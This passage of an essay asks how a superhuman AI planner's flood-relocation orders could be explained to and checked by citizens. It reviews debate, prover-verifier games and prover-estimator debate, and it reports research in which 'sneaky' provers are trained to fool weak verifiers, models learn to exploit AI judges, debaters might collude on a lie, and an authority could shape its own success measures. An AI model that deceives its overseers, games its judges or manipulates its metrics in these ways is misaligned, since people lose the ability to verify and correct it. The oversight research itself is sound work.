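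Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, presents a guide that falls between the summary and the code, written with help from several AI systems in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A specialist can therefore follow how the result depends on these hypotheses, but must still rely on the computer to establish them.

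| Version | Length | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Every step, in code that nobody has read through |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version, 22 November | 265 pages | A classical account that relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Shortened Lean proof, 25 November | About 300,000 lines in the readable edition and 76,000 in the compact one | Every step, rewritten |
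| Online guide | Three sentences | The outline, without the hard part |

A team from Anthropic worked with Claude to produce a compact edition of the proof, which is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same theorems. Most of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof, which few people could have known on 20 November. When someone finds a machine's argument impossible to follow, the reason may be that the draft is badly written.

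Mathematicians still expect to spend a long time on the proof. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes finding the right proof of a result after the first one. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

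The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, explain why a certificate leaves many mathematicians dissatisfied. An ordinary proof lets people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, because in principle they can work through it themselves. A formal proof that nobody can follow gives them certainty but not ideas they can share and extend. This is a fair description of the situation in late November, but "empty" seems premature because the proof was then cut by most of its length in five days.

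Mathematicians have faced something similar. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the classification of finite simple groups, a twentieth-century result whose proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Readers who could not master all of it could rely on specialists who had mastered parts. People in a valley could do the same with a very long argument, provided that someone somewhere had learned each part, and that work has barely begun for the Riemann proof.

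### Length or alien concepts

Nothing so far suggests that the Riemann proof contains ideas people cannot learn. Tao had said earlier in the year that such a problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or an entirely new connection between fields. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no such new mathematics in it. He is not a mathematician, and he compares the method to the way a chess computer wins by searching further than any person can. On his account, the proof is extreme mainly in its length.

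Machines do invent new mathematical tools, though. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts the results that OpenAI released in October into those that contain new tools and those that combine known ones. One new tool, which helps to settle a conjecture about how many electrons an atom can hold, is to ask what the electrons would be doing given a blurred and unlabelled observation of their positions. No person had thought of using it, yet a physicist can grasp the idea from one sentence, so a concept that is missing from H can still be easy for people to learn.

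This evidence is biased because people chose the problems and stated them in human terms, and the models had learned from human mathematics. A planner that had learned directly from rivers for years might develop concepts much further from ours.

### Explaining infection to ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines the far end of that range in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, where humans serve ant colonies and write memoirs about it. In one memoir, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. Then a fungus arrives, and "Explaining infectious disease to the ants was simply impossible", so the colonies die.

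In another memoir, the humans are allowed to act on what they know, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand that. Many colonies still collapse. Similarly, if a government allowed the planner to give only orders that it could teach people to understand, everyone might be well informed, but some people might drown as a result.

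Conitzer considers whether we would really be in the ants' position. On a more hopeful view, superintelligent AI might understand each subject only as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He finds it implausible that human intelligence is already close to a ceiling, since humans appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let us keep extending what we can understand, but this would help enough only if nothing important were permanently beyond our understanding, and he sees no reason to be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near our limits, because after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of it.

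The quantum example seems to me to point partly the other way. Physicists may be unable to picture what an electron is doing, but they can apply the theory to new cases, catch each other's errors and say which change in an experiment would alter the result. Judged by what learners can do, they understand a great deal. Ants can't do these things with infection. People also have writing, mathematics and schools, so they can acquire concepts their grandparents lacked, and the grandmasters acquired some in a few sittings. This is a reason to doubt that the concept gap would be as wide as the one between us and ants, but not a reason to doubt that a gap would exist.

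Conitzer also allows that dangerous AI might surpass us mainly in speed, scale or particular skills, without understanding the world better in every way. Teaching would be much more likely to work with such a system. We cannot tell from a failed lesson which kind of system we have, because the concept may be too hard for people to learn or the teacher may be bad. Success is more informative, because a resident who can sort undercut homes correctly has shown that this particular concept can be learned.

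In one of the later memoirs, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that could understand the options would no longer be the same creatures. Theories of public justification based on what idealized citizens would accept face the same problem when the planner is superhuman. The couple would still be recognisably themselves after a good course in hydrology, but if they could read the planner's reasoning in an afternoon, they might be different people, whose acceptance would tell us little about what the actual couple would accept.

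### Who chooses the lessons

Suppose the planner's reasoning can be taught, and the planner offers the valley's residents a course with nine lessons on rivers and one on compensation. Everything in the course is true, and the residents who finish it can pass a hard exam on erosion. They will also have learned to think of the orders as a question about water. A resident who had instead spent nine lessons on how governments value homes and lives might think of the same orders as a question about money, and be much more inclined to appeal.

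A course's influence may be harder to notice than a misleading page's. A neighbour could later supply the facts a page left out, but a course also shapes the concepts people use to judge what they hear afterwards. The planner could mislead residents this way without intending to. If it selects the material people learn most easily, as the filter in the chess study did, they will get a picture of its reasoning that omits the difficult parts, which may be the parts most open to dispute.

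The chess study scored players by how often they agreed with their teacher, AlphaZero. That was reasonable, because AlphaZero's record of winning games is independent evidence that its moves are good. The planner has no such record for trading off homes against safety, so a course that rewarded residents for reaching the planner's conclusions would train them simply to agree.

Human teachers also choose what to teach, and we still trust educated people to judge for themselves. But pupils have many teachers, few of whom gain anything from a particular verdict, and can read books their teachers dislike. The valley could imitate this by letting residents who oppose the orders choose half the lessons, and by having another AI system, with no stake in the orders, teach some of them. A second system can find mistakes that the first one's makers miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*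 (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed all of them, although the papers' main conclusions survived.

Somebody other than the planner should also write the exam. It could contain twenty orders, ten sound and ten with an error that outsiders planted. A resident who approved all twenty would get half marks, even if they could fluently repeat the planner's reasons.

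Even so, few households could finish a long course in the weeks they have to appeal. A few dozen residents might take it in advance and advise the others, much as specialists in mathematics advise other mathematicians. But the couple would still have to decide whether to believe the neighbours who understood the order.

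## Checking an explanation of reasoning one cannot reconstruct

The couple would depend less on their neighbours if they could test their page without learning hydrology. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that someone with little computing power can check claims they could never have worked out themselves, if they can question whoever makes them.

### Convinced without knowing why

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would get twenty answers right in a row less than once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰).

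In an interactive proof, a prover can convince a weaker verifier of a true claim but would almost certainly fail with a false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a verifier with limited time can question a prover with unlimited computing power to check any computation that needs only limited memory, even one that might take exponentially long to carry out.

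The ball test is also a zero-knowledge proof, because the man learns only that the balls differ, not which one is red. His belief is fully warranted even though he still can't see the difference.

If the planner could prove in this way that an order was right, the household would have excellent grounds for believing it but no reasons it could weigh, dispute or apply to the house next door. It would still need the page for those reasons, but the proof could show that the page was faithful. The household wouldn't have to understand why the page was faithful, just as the man doesn't have to see colours.

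The man and his friend agree exactly on what she is claiming, but "This page is faithful" becomes an exact claim only once the government has specified the record of the planner's reasoning and the what-if questions the page must answer.

### Debate over a summary

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a related method for AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear the whole case for either place, because a debater who abandons a line of argument loses.

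A debate can therefore be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice lies about how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Bob makes her give a separate count for each half of the range and points to a half where her count is wrong. After about forty halvings, one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test.

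In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent without that requirement. The government should likewise have to finalise its pages and the planner's record before anyone challenges them.

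Irving and colleagues also describe a debate in which one debater summarises many lines of evidence and the other may attack any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations add up, as the costs of flood damage do, but are unsure about other cases. They are also unsure how well judges would cope with arguments that use concepts the judges lack. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that if all left adjoints are unique and this functor is a left adjoint, then it is unique, but much expert reasoning is less formal.

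Recent trials with people are mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent before. That is only a little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single AI adviser arguing for one statement did not help.

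Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. They gave AI judges programming and logic problems, and had a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge treated the objections as testimony and checked less for itself than it had without a critic. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

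Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests an inexpensive measure for the valley. The government could attach to each page a short list of another system's objections, each based on something the household can look up.

### Training a writer for a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a strong model to write solutions that a weak one could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a large prover, which was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They trained the next round's verifier on both kinds of solution.

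The aims are completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, however cleverly a prover of the same kind has written it.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model had trained only to get answers right, people became slower and less accurate at judging its work. When it had trained against the small verifier, they got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. The gap between a household and a superhuman planner could easily be too wide for this kind of training to work.

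An earlier method of making solutions easier to check also made them less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that accuracy was 60 per cent instead of 80. They avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in checkable form. In their test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of the earlier method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

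Kim and Lee call their translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8 per cent of the time, but the translator could have reached that answer by a completely different argument. Kirchner and colleagues state that their method checks whether a solution is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". In the valley, either method might produce good arguments for the orders but give households a false idea of how the planner had decided.

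The training could perhaps base its rewards on whether a page correctly predicts what the planner would do in changed cases, rather than on whether the answer is right. The government could check these predictions by running the planner, so it would not need the known answers about floods that Kirchner and colleagues' method would otherwise require. A sneaky writer would then produce unfaithful pages that readers accept, and readers could practise on them.

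### Opening any sentence

A page could also let readers open any sentence to see the reasoning behind it. Suppose the page has ten sentences and each opens into ten more, until the seventh level has ten million elementary steps. A reader who opens one sentence at each level reads only 70 sentences in total. She checks whether each group of ten she opens supports the sentence above it, and at the last level she also checks the steps themselves.

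In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, researcher Sam Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on will ultimately rest on a context where a human fully understood why it was correct. Opening sentences offers that understanding for one line of reasoning at a time, which a zero-knowledge proof never does.

The planner might have to write the lower levels of the explanation only when someone asks for them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short. But a planner that writes support on demand can invent it to suit the question, so readers would have to check whether the support for different sentences is consistent.

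Reading steps at random is better at catching careless work than at catching a single well-placed flaw. If one bottom-level step in a hundred is wrong, a reader who sees ten has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an error, and a thousand households reading ten each would find many. If only one step in ten million is wrong, the same households have about one chance in a thousand of finding it between them, so somebody has to know where to look.

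### Flaws that nobody can locate

In a debate, a second AI system can look for faults in the explanation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one system writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. The two argue about one function, then one step in it, and finally which version of a library the program uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest.

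Debate fails as a check if the critic knows that the argument is wrong but not where. For example, a very large number may be the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. If it guesses and challenges one range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more.

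Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. An honest debater can always win under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, but only because the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. If the planner's reasoning were written out this way, people would again face a lifetime of reading.

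Prover-estimator debate shifts the job of finding the flaw to the prover. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only gives a probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one a person can judge. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimator's probability was.

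Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so a prover gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

The proof needs two assumptions for an honest prover to succeed. One is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

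P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

for some fixed number ρ, ideally a small one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Here ρ is 4, so a 5 per cent doubt about every study creates at most a 20 per cent doubt about what the majority of studies show. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, and the same small doubts can add up to 50 per cent.

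With *d* levels below the opening claim, the theorem has two parts:

honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover's average payoff ≤ P(its answers are correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The second part needs neither assumption. For any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's payoff within this limit without vastly more computing power, and η is a margin of error that shrinks as the estimator does more computation. A prover that is wrong half the time therefore gets at most about half the payoff an honest prover is guaranteed. But the difference can be tiny. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 3, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256, and η has to be even smaller. The theorem also concerns averages over many questions, but a household has only one order.

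The method rejects a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable. This errs on the side of caution, but it could hurt a planner whose best decisions rest on unstable arguments. The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier definition of stability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train models on the full method. It did not produce truthful reasoning, because the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not to the models' size. But they started from a model with only a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so larger models might do better.

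### Challenging the valley's pages

A simpler contest would leave less to judgement. The government publishes its pages and deposits a copy of the planner with a court. A challenger looks for a household, real or imaginary, for which a page implies one decision and the planner makes another. Readers who don't know the planner's decision write down the decision they think the page implies, and the court runs the planner. If the readers' answers differ from the planner's, the challenger wins and the government must correct the page.

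A challenger with access to the planner could refute the risk page immediately by pointing to a cheap home at moderate risk, while an inspector who picked households at random would need to try about 14 to have an even chance of finding one of the 50 errors. The challenger could refute the cost page too. Since any readable page may contain some errors, a challenger should win only by finding an error that the government has not disclosed. The government could then defend the cost page by listing its 70 exceptions. It could also list the risk page's 50, but anyone who looked up the addresses would see that all the homes were cheap.

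A page that implied nothing would never lose the contest, so the court should count leaving out a material fact as an error. Even then, the contest would catch only some faults.

| Fault in the page | Case that might expose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It omits compensation costs | A home at moderate risk that would cost £50,000 to compensate | Exposed |
| It cites low ground, but the planner relied on old drains | A low street with new drains | Exposed |
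| It relies on risk grades that nobody can interpret | None, if the challenger has to accept the grades | Missed |
| It omits a flood wall that would have saved the street | None, if every question is about who has to move | Missed |

The government could close the third gap by stating the grades in terms people can measure, such as height above the river, so that challengers could test them too. To close the fourth, it would have to let challengers ask what the planner would do with a larger budget. No counterexample could show that it was unfair to move people because their homes were cheap, but an accurate page would at least let people argue about whether it was.

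The court might run the wrong copy of the planner, by mistake or on purpose. If a challenger's own copy gave a different answer, Irving and colleagues' halving method could find the first step at which the two runs differed. For a run of a trillion steps, that would again take about forty halvings. This works only if the planner uses no randomness, or if everyone fixes the random numbers beforehand.

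### Who does the checking

Anyone can confirm a counterexample once it has been found, so people rely on an AI challenger to find errors but don't have to trust its judgement of them. This reduces the household's problem. A page that survives the challenge is harder to interpret. Suppose one page in ten is unfaithful. If the challenger would expose 80 per cent of unfaithful pages, a page that survives has about a 2 per cent chance of being unfaithful. If it would expose only 10 per cent, the chance is still about 9 per cent.

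Outsiders could estimate the challenger's success rate by planting unfaithful pages among the real ones, perhaps using a sneaky writer like Kirchner and colleagues' to make them harder to detect. However, the planner's own errors might be subtler than any they could plant. A challenger built from the same model as the planner might also miss the same errors, while a much weaker one might miss lies that an equal could refute. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which every oversight method tested became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Irving and colleagues also warn that if both debaters are rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on a lie, so the challenger should be rewarded only if it wins.

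If an AI system judges whether a page is misleading, and nobody can confirm its verdict the way they can confirm a counterexample, the household has to trust a second system instead of the first. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

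Training creates further risks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But when critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every case through length alone, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show that debate makes explanations faithful.

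Groups of people may be better judges than individuals. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, while no way of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy. A panel of residents could decide what a page implies to ordinary readers, which needs no expertise in rivers. The format should also suit the judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest AI judges did 6.3 per cent better when two systems resolved their disagreement step by step than when they debated, although stronger judges did slightly worse. Households might likewise prefer an agreed list of facts to an argument.

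Some unfaithful pages would get through. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out how debate might support an argument that an AI research system is safe, and one of its four main claims is that the setting can tolerate some errors. Errors are harder to accept here because a family may not get its house back, whereas a research programme can often repeat an experiment. Each household should therefore be able to demand a challenge to its own page before it has to leave, even if officials have already tested a sample of the others.

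## Whether a simplified explanation can justify power

Suppose the couple on Mill Lane have a page that has survived every challenge, including one they demanded themselves. A sceptic could accept that the page is faithful and still deny that it justifies the order. The argument has four steps:

1. Those who exercise power must justify it with reasons that the people subject to it can assess.
2. Citizens cannot assess a superhuman system's full reasons.
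3. A simplified explanation omits or distorts some of those reasons.
4. So what citizens assess is not what justifies the decision.

If this is right, the couple have assessed one argument for moving, but the order is based on a different one that they could never judge. The order would then lack public justification, no matter how carefully anyone had checked the page.

Hardly anyone would deny that short explanations leave things out. The other claims are more disputable, and the last doesn't quite follow from the rest, because some of the reasons for a decision may be enough to justify it. A surgeon with nine reasons for an operation may justify it to the patient by giving three. The sceptic needs the further premise that the justification depends on what the explanation leaves out.

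### Judging the planner by its results

Rost reaches the sceptic's conclusion about an imagined superintelligent authority that has a limited mandate, at least tries to do its job, and is formally subject to suspension by human institutions. If citizens cannot understand its reasoning, they cannot tell whether its justifications are ones that all reasonable people could accept. Rost thinks better institutions could fix some of this authority's other faults, such as everyone's dependence on a single system, but that they could not fix this one, because doing so would require a new theory of what justification is.

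An obvious reply is to judge the authority by its results. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. People don't need to understand its reasoning for that, but they do need to be able to judge its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but sees two difficulties. The authority changes the world it acts on, so people struggle to tell what would have happened without it. It may also understand the measures of its success well enough to shape them.

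Judging the authority by its results also leads to a regress. Citizens need a good measure of success, but to know whether a measure is good, they have to understand how it relates to what they value, and the authority may be the only one that can work this out. In the valley, the government might count drownings. Suppose that moving 200 households separated neighbours who had looked in on one another, and some old people died alone as a result. The drowning figures would still look excellent. Somebody would have to connect those deaths with the moves to see that drownings were the wrong measure, and that might take the planner's own understanding of the valley.

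The regress probably stops sooner than Rost suggests, at least in some cases. People often notice that a measure is bad without being able to design a better one. A family whose grandmother died alone would know that the drowning figures did not include her. But people could easily miss harms that were small, delayed or spread over thousands of households. Rost suggests restricting such an authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes. The planner could then forecast floods, since each flood tests the forecasts, but could not decide how many homes to sacrifice for safety.

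Rost also argues that the usual checks on experts would all fail at once. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature, which can replace its leaders. Legislators can judge the bank's performance with help from economists. If they could not judge the planner's performance, they would learn little from questioning it and would not know when to dismiss it. Short explanations would not solve this problem if the legislators had to rely on them too.

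Rost's test could be called rigged, because it comes from theories that require reasoning citizens can follow, and Rost applies it to a system defined as beyond their understanding. Rost replies that the test gives mixed results for human institutions. For example, central banks largely meet its accountability requirement, while the sentencing program COMPAS partly fails its legitimacy requirement. This doesn't answer the objection, since a test could sort human institutions sensibly and still be impossible for anything superhuman to pass. Rost's other reply is better. It is to state the theory's commitments openly and ask whether the failure counts against the system or the theory.

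### Whether legitimacy can be hidden

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, would say that it counts against the theory. He finds the demand for visible justification in many writers besides Rawls. Jeremy Waldron, for example, wanted the social order to be explainable at "the tribunal of each person's understanding".

Brinkmann calls a value transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could realistically find out whether something has it. He imagines a country that conscripts a man called Anthony to fight in a war that is just, but only for reasons its leaders keep secret. He admits that the case is troubling but still thinks that legitimacy can be hidden, and gives two arguments.

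The direct argument is that extreme injustice makes power illegitimate, and people cannot always see extreme injustice. To show that injustice can be hidden, Brinkmann describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. His tutors treat him more harshly than they treat his classmates, his classmates exclude him, and he eventually drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter, and Smith decides that he lacked talent. Brinkmann adds that many people of ordinary ability in slave-owning and colonial societies were in no position to see how unjust those societies were.

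The indirect argument is that we use the idea of legitimacy to criticise existing power. Even if a society's institutions persuaded nearly everyone that its economic order was fair, a critic could still be right to call that order illegitimate. If legitimacy depended on what people could find out in their circumstances, a regime could protect itself from criticism by keeping them ignorant.

Both arguments show that people can be unable to tell whether power is legitimate, but the sceptic can accept that. Reasons that people can assess may be necessary for legitimacy without being sufficient, and hidden injustice may also destroy it. The indirect argument slightly helps the sceptic, because a critic whom nobody believes today may persuade a later generation, while nobody could ever make a criticism that depended on concepts beyond human reach.

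Another of Brinkmann's cases is harder for the sceptic. A radical feminist government is dismantling patriarchy, and some sexists cannot see that it has any right to rule. Brinkmann thinks it may still be entitled to their obedience. If so, power can be legitimate over people who cannot recognise the reasons for it. The sceptic could answer that many other citizens can assess and debate those reasons, whereas nobody in the valley could if the planner's reasoning were incomprehensible.

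A defender of transparency might require only that people could understand the justification after long study. Brinkmann replies that he could learn quantum mechanics with years of work, but knowledge that remote does not guide anyone's actions or settle disputes between citizens. Offering the couple a long course in hydrology would have the same problem if the government gave them only a few weeks to move.

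The philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithms is illegitimate because it is opaque. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so he concludes that the usual standards apply to them with less force. In the valley, this seems to excuse the government as well as the planner. The planner may owe the couple nothing, but the government that appointed it and enforces its orders still has obligations to them.

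Volkov's argument is still useful for working out what the couple lose if they cannot follow the reasoning. They may be unable to catch a mistake, object to an unfair trade-off, or vote against a policy they would reject if they knew of it. A page that let them do these things would remove much of the case for insisting on the full reasons.

If a very strict version of the sceptic's first claim were true, ordinary governments would be unjustified too. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that public-reason objections to epistocracy, or rule by those with the relevant knowledge, would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. For example, no voter can assess all the reasons for approving a new drug. The sceptic would do better to require that people can assess enough of the reasons to justify the decision.

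### Simple reasons from difficult reasoning

The reasons for a decision can be much simpler than the reasoning that found them, so citizens may be able to assess the planner's reasons even if they cannot assess its reasoning. The planner may need a superhuman search to choose 200 homes out of 1,000, but its case for moving one family may be that a flood would fill their house to the ceiling, and that the government would rather pay £300,000 than risk four lives. A surveyor can measure the ground, and anyone can argue about how much the government should pay to protect a life.

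This reply does not work for every kind of reason. Suppose a salesman has to visit twenty towns and return home. If somebody gives him a 900-mile route, he can check its length by adding up the distances. To accept that no shorter route exists, he needs a clever argument or a great deal of trust, because there are about 1.2 billion billion possible round trips. Governments that use coercion usually make a similar claim, that nothing less harmful would have worked. The family can check that its house is low, but it cannot check whether some combination of walls, pumps and upstream planting would have saved it.

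The government could make the weaker claim that the planner's scheme is better than every alternative anyone has proposed, which people can check one alternative at a time. Those who object would then have to come up with the alternatives. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) identifies the same burden in challenges to automated decisions, where the person affected has to detect the error. A family with a few weeks and no model of the river will not propose many alternatives, so the government would have to pay somebody to do it for them.

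The couple also need to know the policy behind the order. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, concludes that descriptions of how a decision came about don't give people the normative basis they need to contest it. Challenging decisions one at a time does little good if the policy built into the system is wrong. The page should therefore state the rate at which the planner trades homes against safety, which is short and can be disputed by people without superhuman abilities.

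But the planner might also have moral reasons that people cannot grasp, perhaps involving an interest of future residents that we have no concept for. The sceptic's second claim would then be true of the planner's reasons as well as its reasoning. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a similar danger in courts, where people may struggle to find clear standards in opinions written by AI agents whose reasoning they cannot understand. It also suggests that AI might make laws more consistent, but this would do little to help the couple's neighbours if they could not work out what standard the decisions followed, and so could not tell whether a similar decision would affect them.

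### Omissions that change nothing

Suppose the couple would reach the same verdict if they knew everything the page leaves out. It is then hard to see what the omissions have cost them. If *P* is the set of reasons on the page, *F* is the full set, and V gives the couple's verdict on the order in light of a set of reasons, the omissions are harmless when:

V(P) = V(F)

Nobody can observe V(F), because the couple cannot read *F*. A tester could instead add each omitted reason separately and see whether the couple changed their minds, but this could miss objections that reverse the verdict only in combination. Suppose the case for the order has a strength of 10, and the page omits three objections with a strength of 4 each. Adding any one of them leaves the couple 6 points in favour, and adding any two leaves them 2 points in favour, but adding all three leaves them 2 points against.

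Somebody therefore has to certify that the omissions are harmless as a whole, and a sceptic will ask who could. Park argues that when a system makes a recommendation with serious consequences, "the model said so" cannot end the discussion. Someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, and whether it answered the question people asked.

The planner knows the most about what it left out, but the couple have reasons not to rely on its word. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that models' reasoning stood up to scrutiny better than the justifications they wrote for an audience. The comparison was uneven, because models defending their reasoning could also see the justification, while models defending the justification could not see the reasoning. One possible cause of the gap is that models writing for users tend not to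 list failure modes and trade-offs, and the couple need to know about the trade-offs.

An outside certifier would need the trust of the whole valley. Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that citizens of a divided society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts. The engineer might trust a university's certificate while the couple might trust only an adviser from their church, in which case neither certificate would be enough for both households.

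Certifying the omissions is at least a smaller job than certifying the order, and a challenger can expose some bad omissions with counterexamples that anyone can confirm. But although a court can run the planner to find out what it would have decided, it has no equivalent test for what the couple would have thought. A panel of residents could read the omitted reasons and vote on whether they matter, if people can understand those reasons.

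Donahue (2022), in *Public justification beyond legitimacy*, asks how laws can be justifiable to people whose beliefs depend so heavily on what others tell them. In his view, public justification depends both on whether a rule looks good to people and on what made it look good, even if they cannot discover the cause, so the couple's verdict is not enough. Two couples might read their pages with equal care and find them equally convincing, yet the order might be justified to only one of them because the other couple's page came from a writer that selected whatever persuaded people best.

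This offers an answer to the sceptic. People need not assess the full reasons, as long as what they do assess is honestly derived from them. But the couple might be unable to tell whether their page was honestly derived, so Lazar's publicity requirement would remain unmet. Their position would be much like that of Anthony, who is fighting in a just war but cannot find out that it is just.

### Educational falsehoods

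The couple's page may contain false statements as well as omissions. Lepoutre argues against the view, held by many philosophers and scientists, that experts should never present falsehoods to the public as true. His opening example is Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official who played down the value of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to protect the supply for health workers. Vinay Prasad responded that scientists must always tell the truth, and Zeynep Pamuk that they should tell no lies, even noble ones. Lepoutre also has qualms about what Fauci did, but he rejects the general rule.

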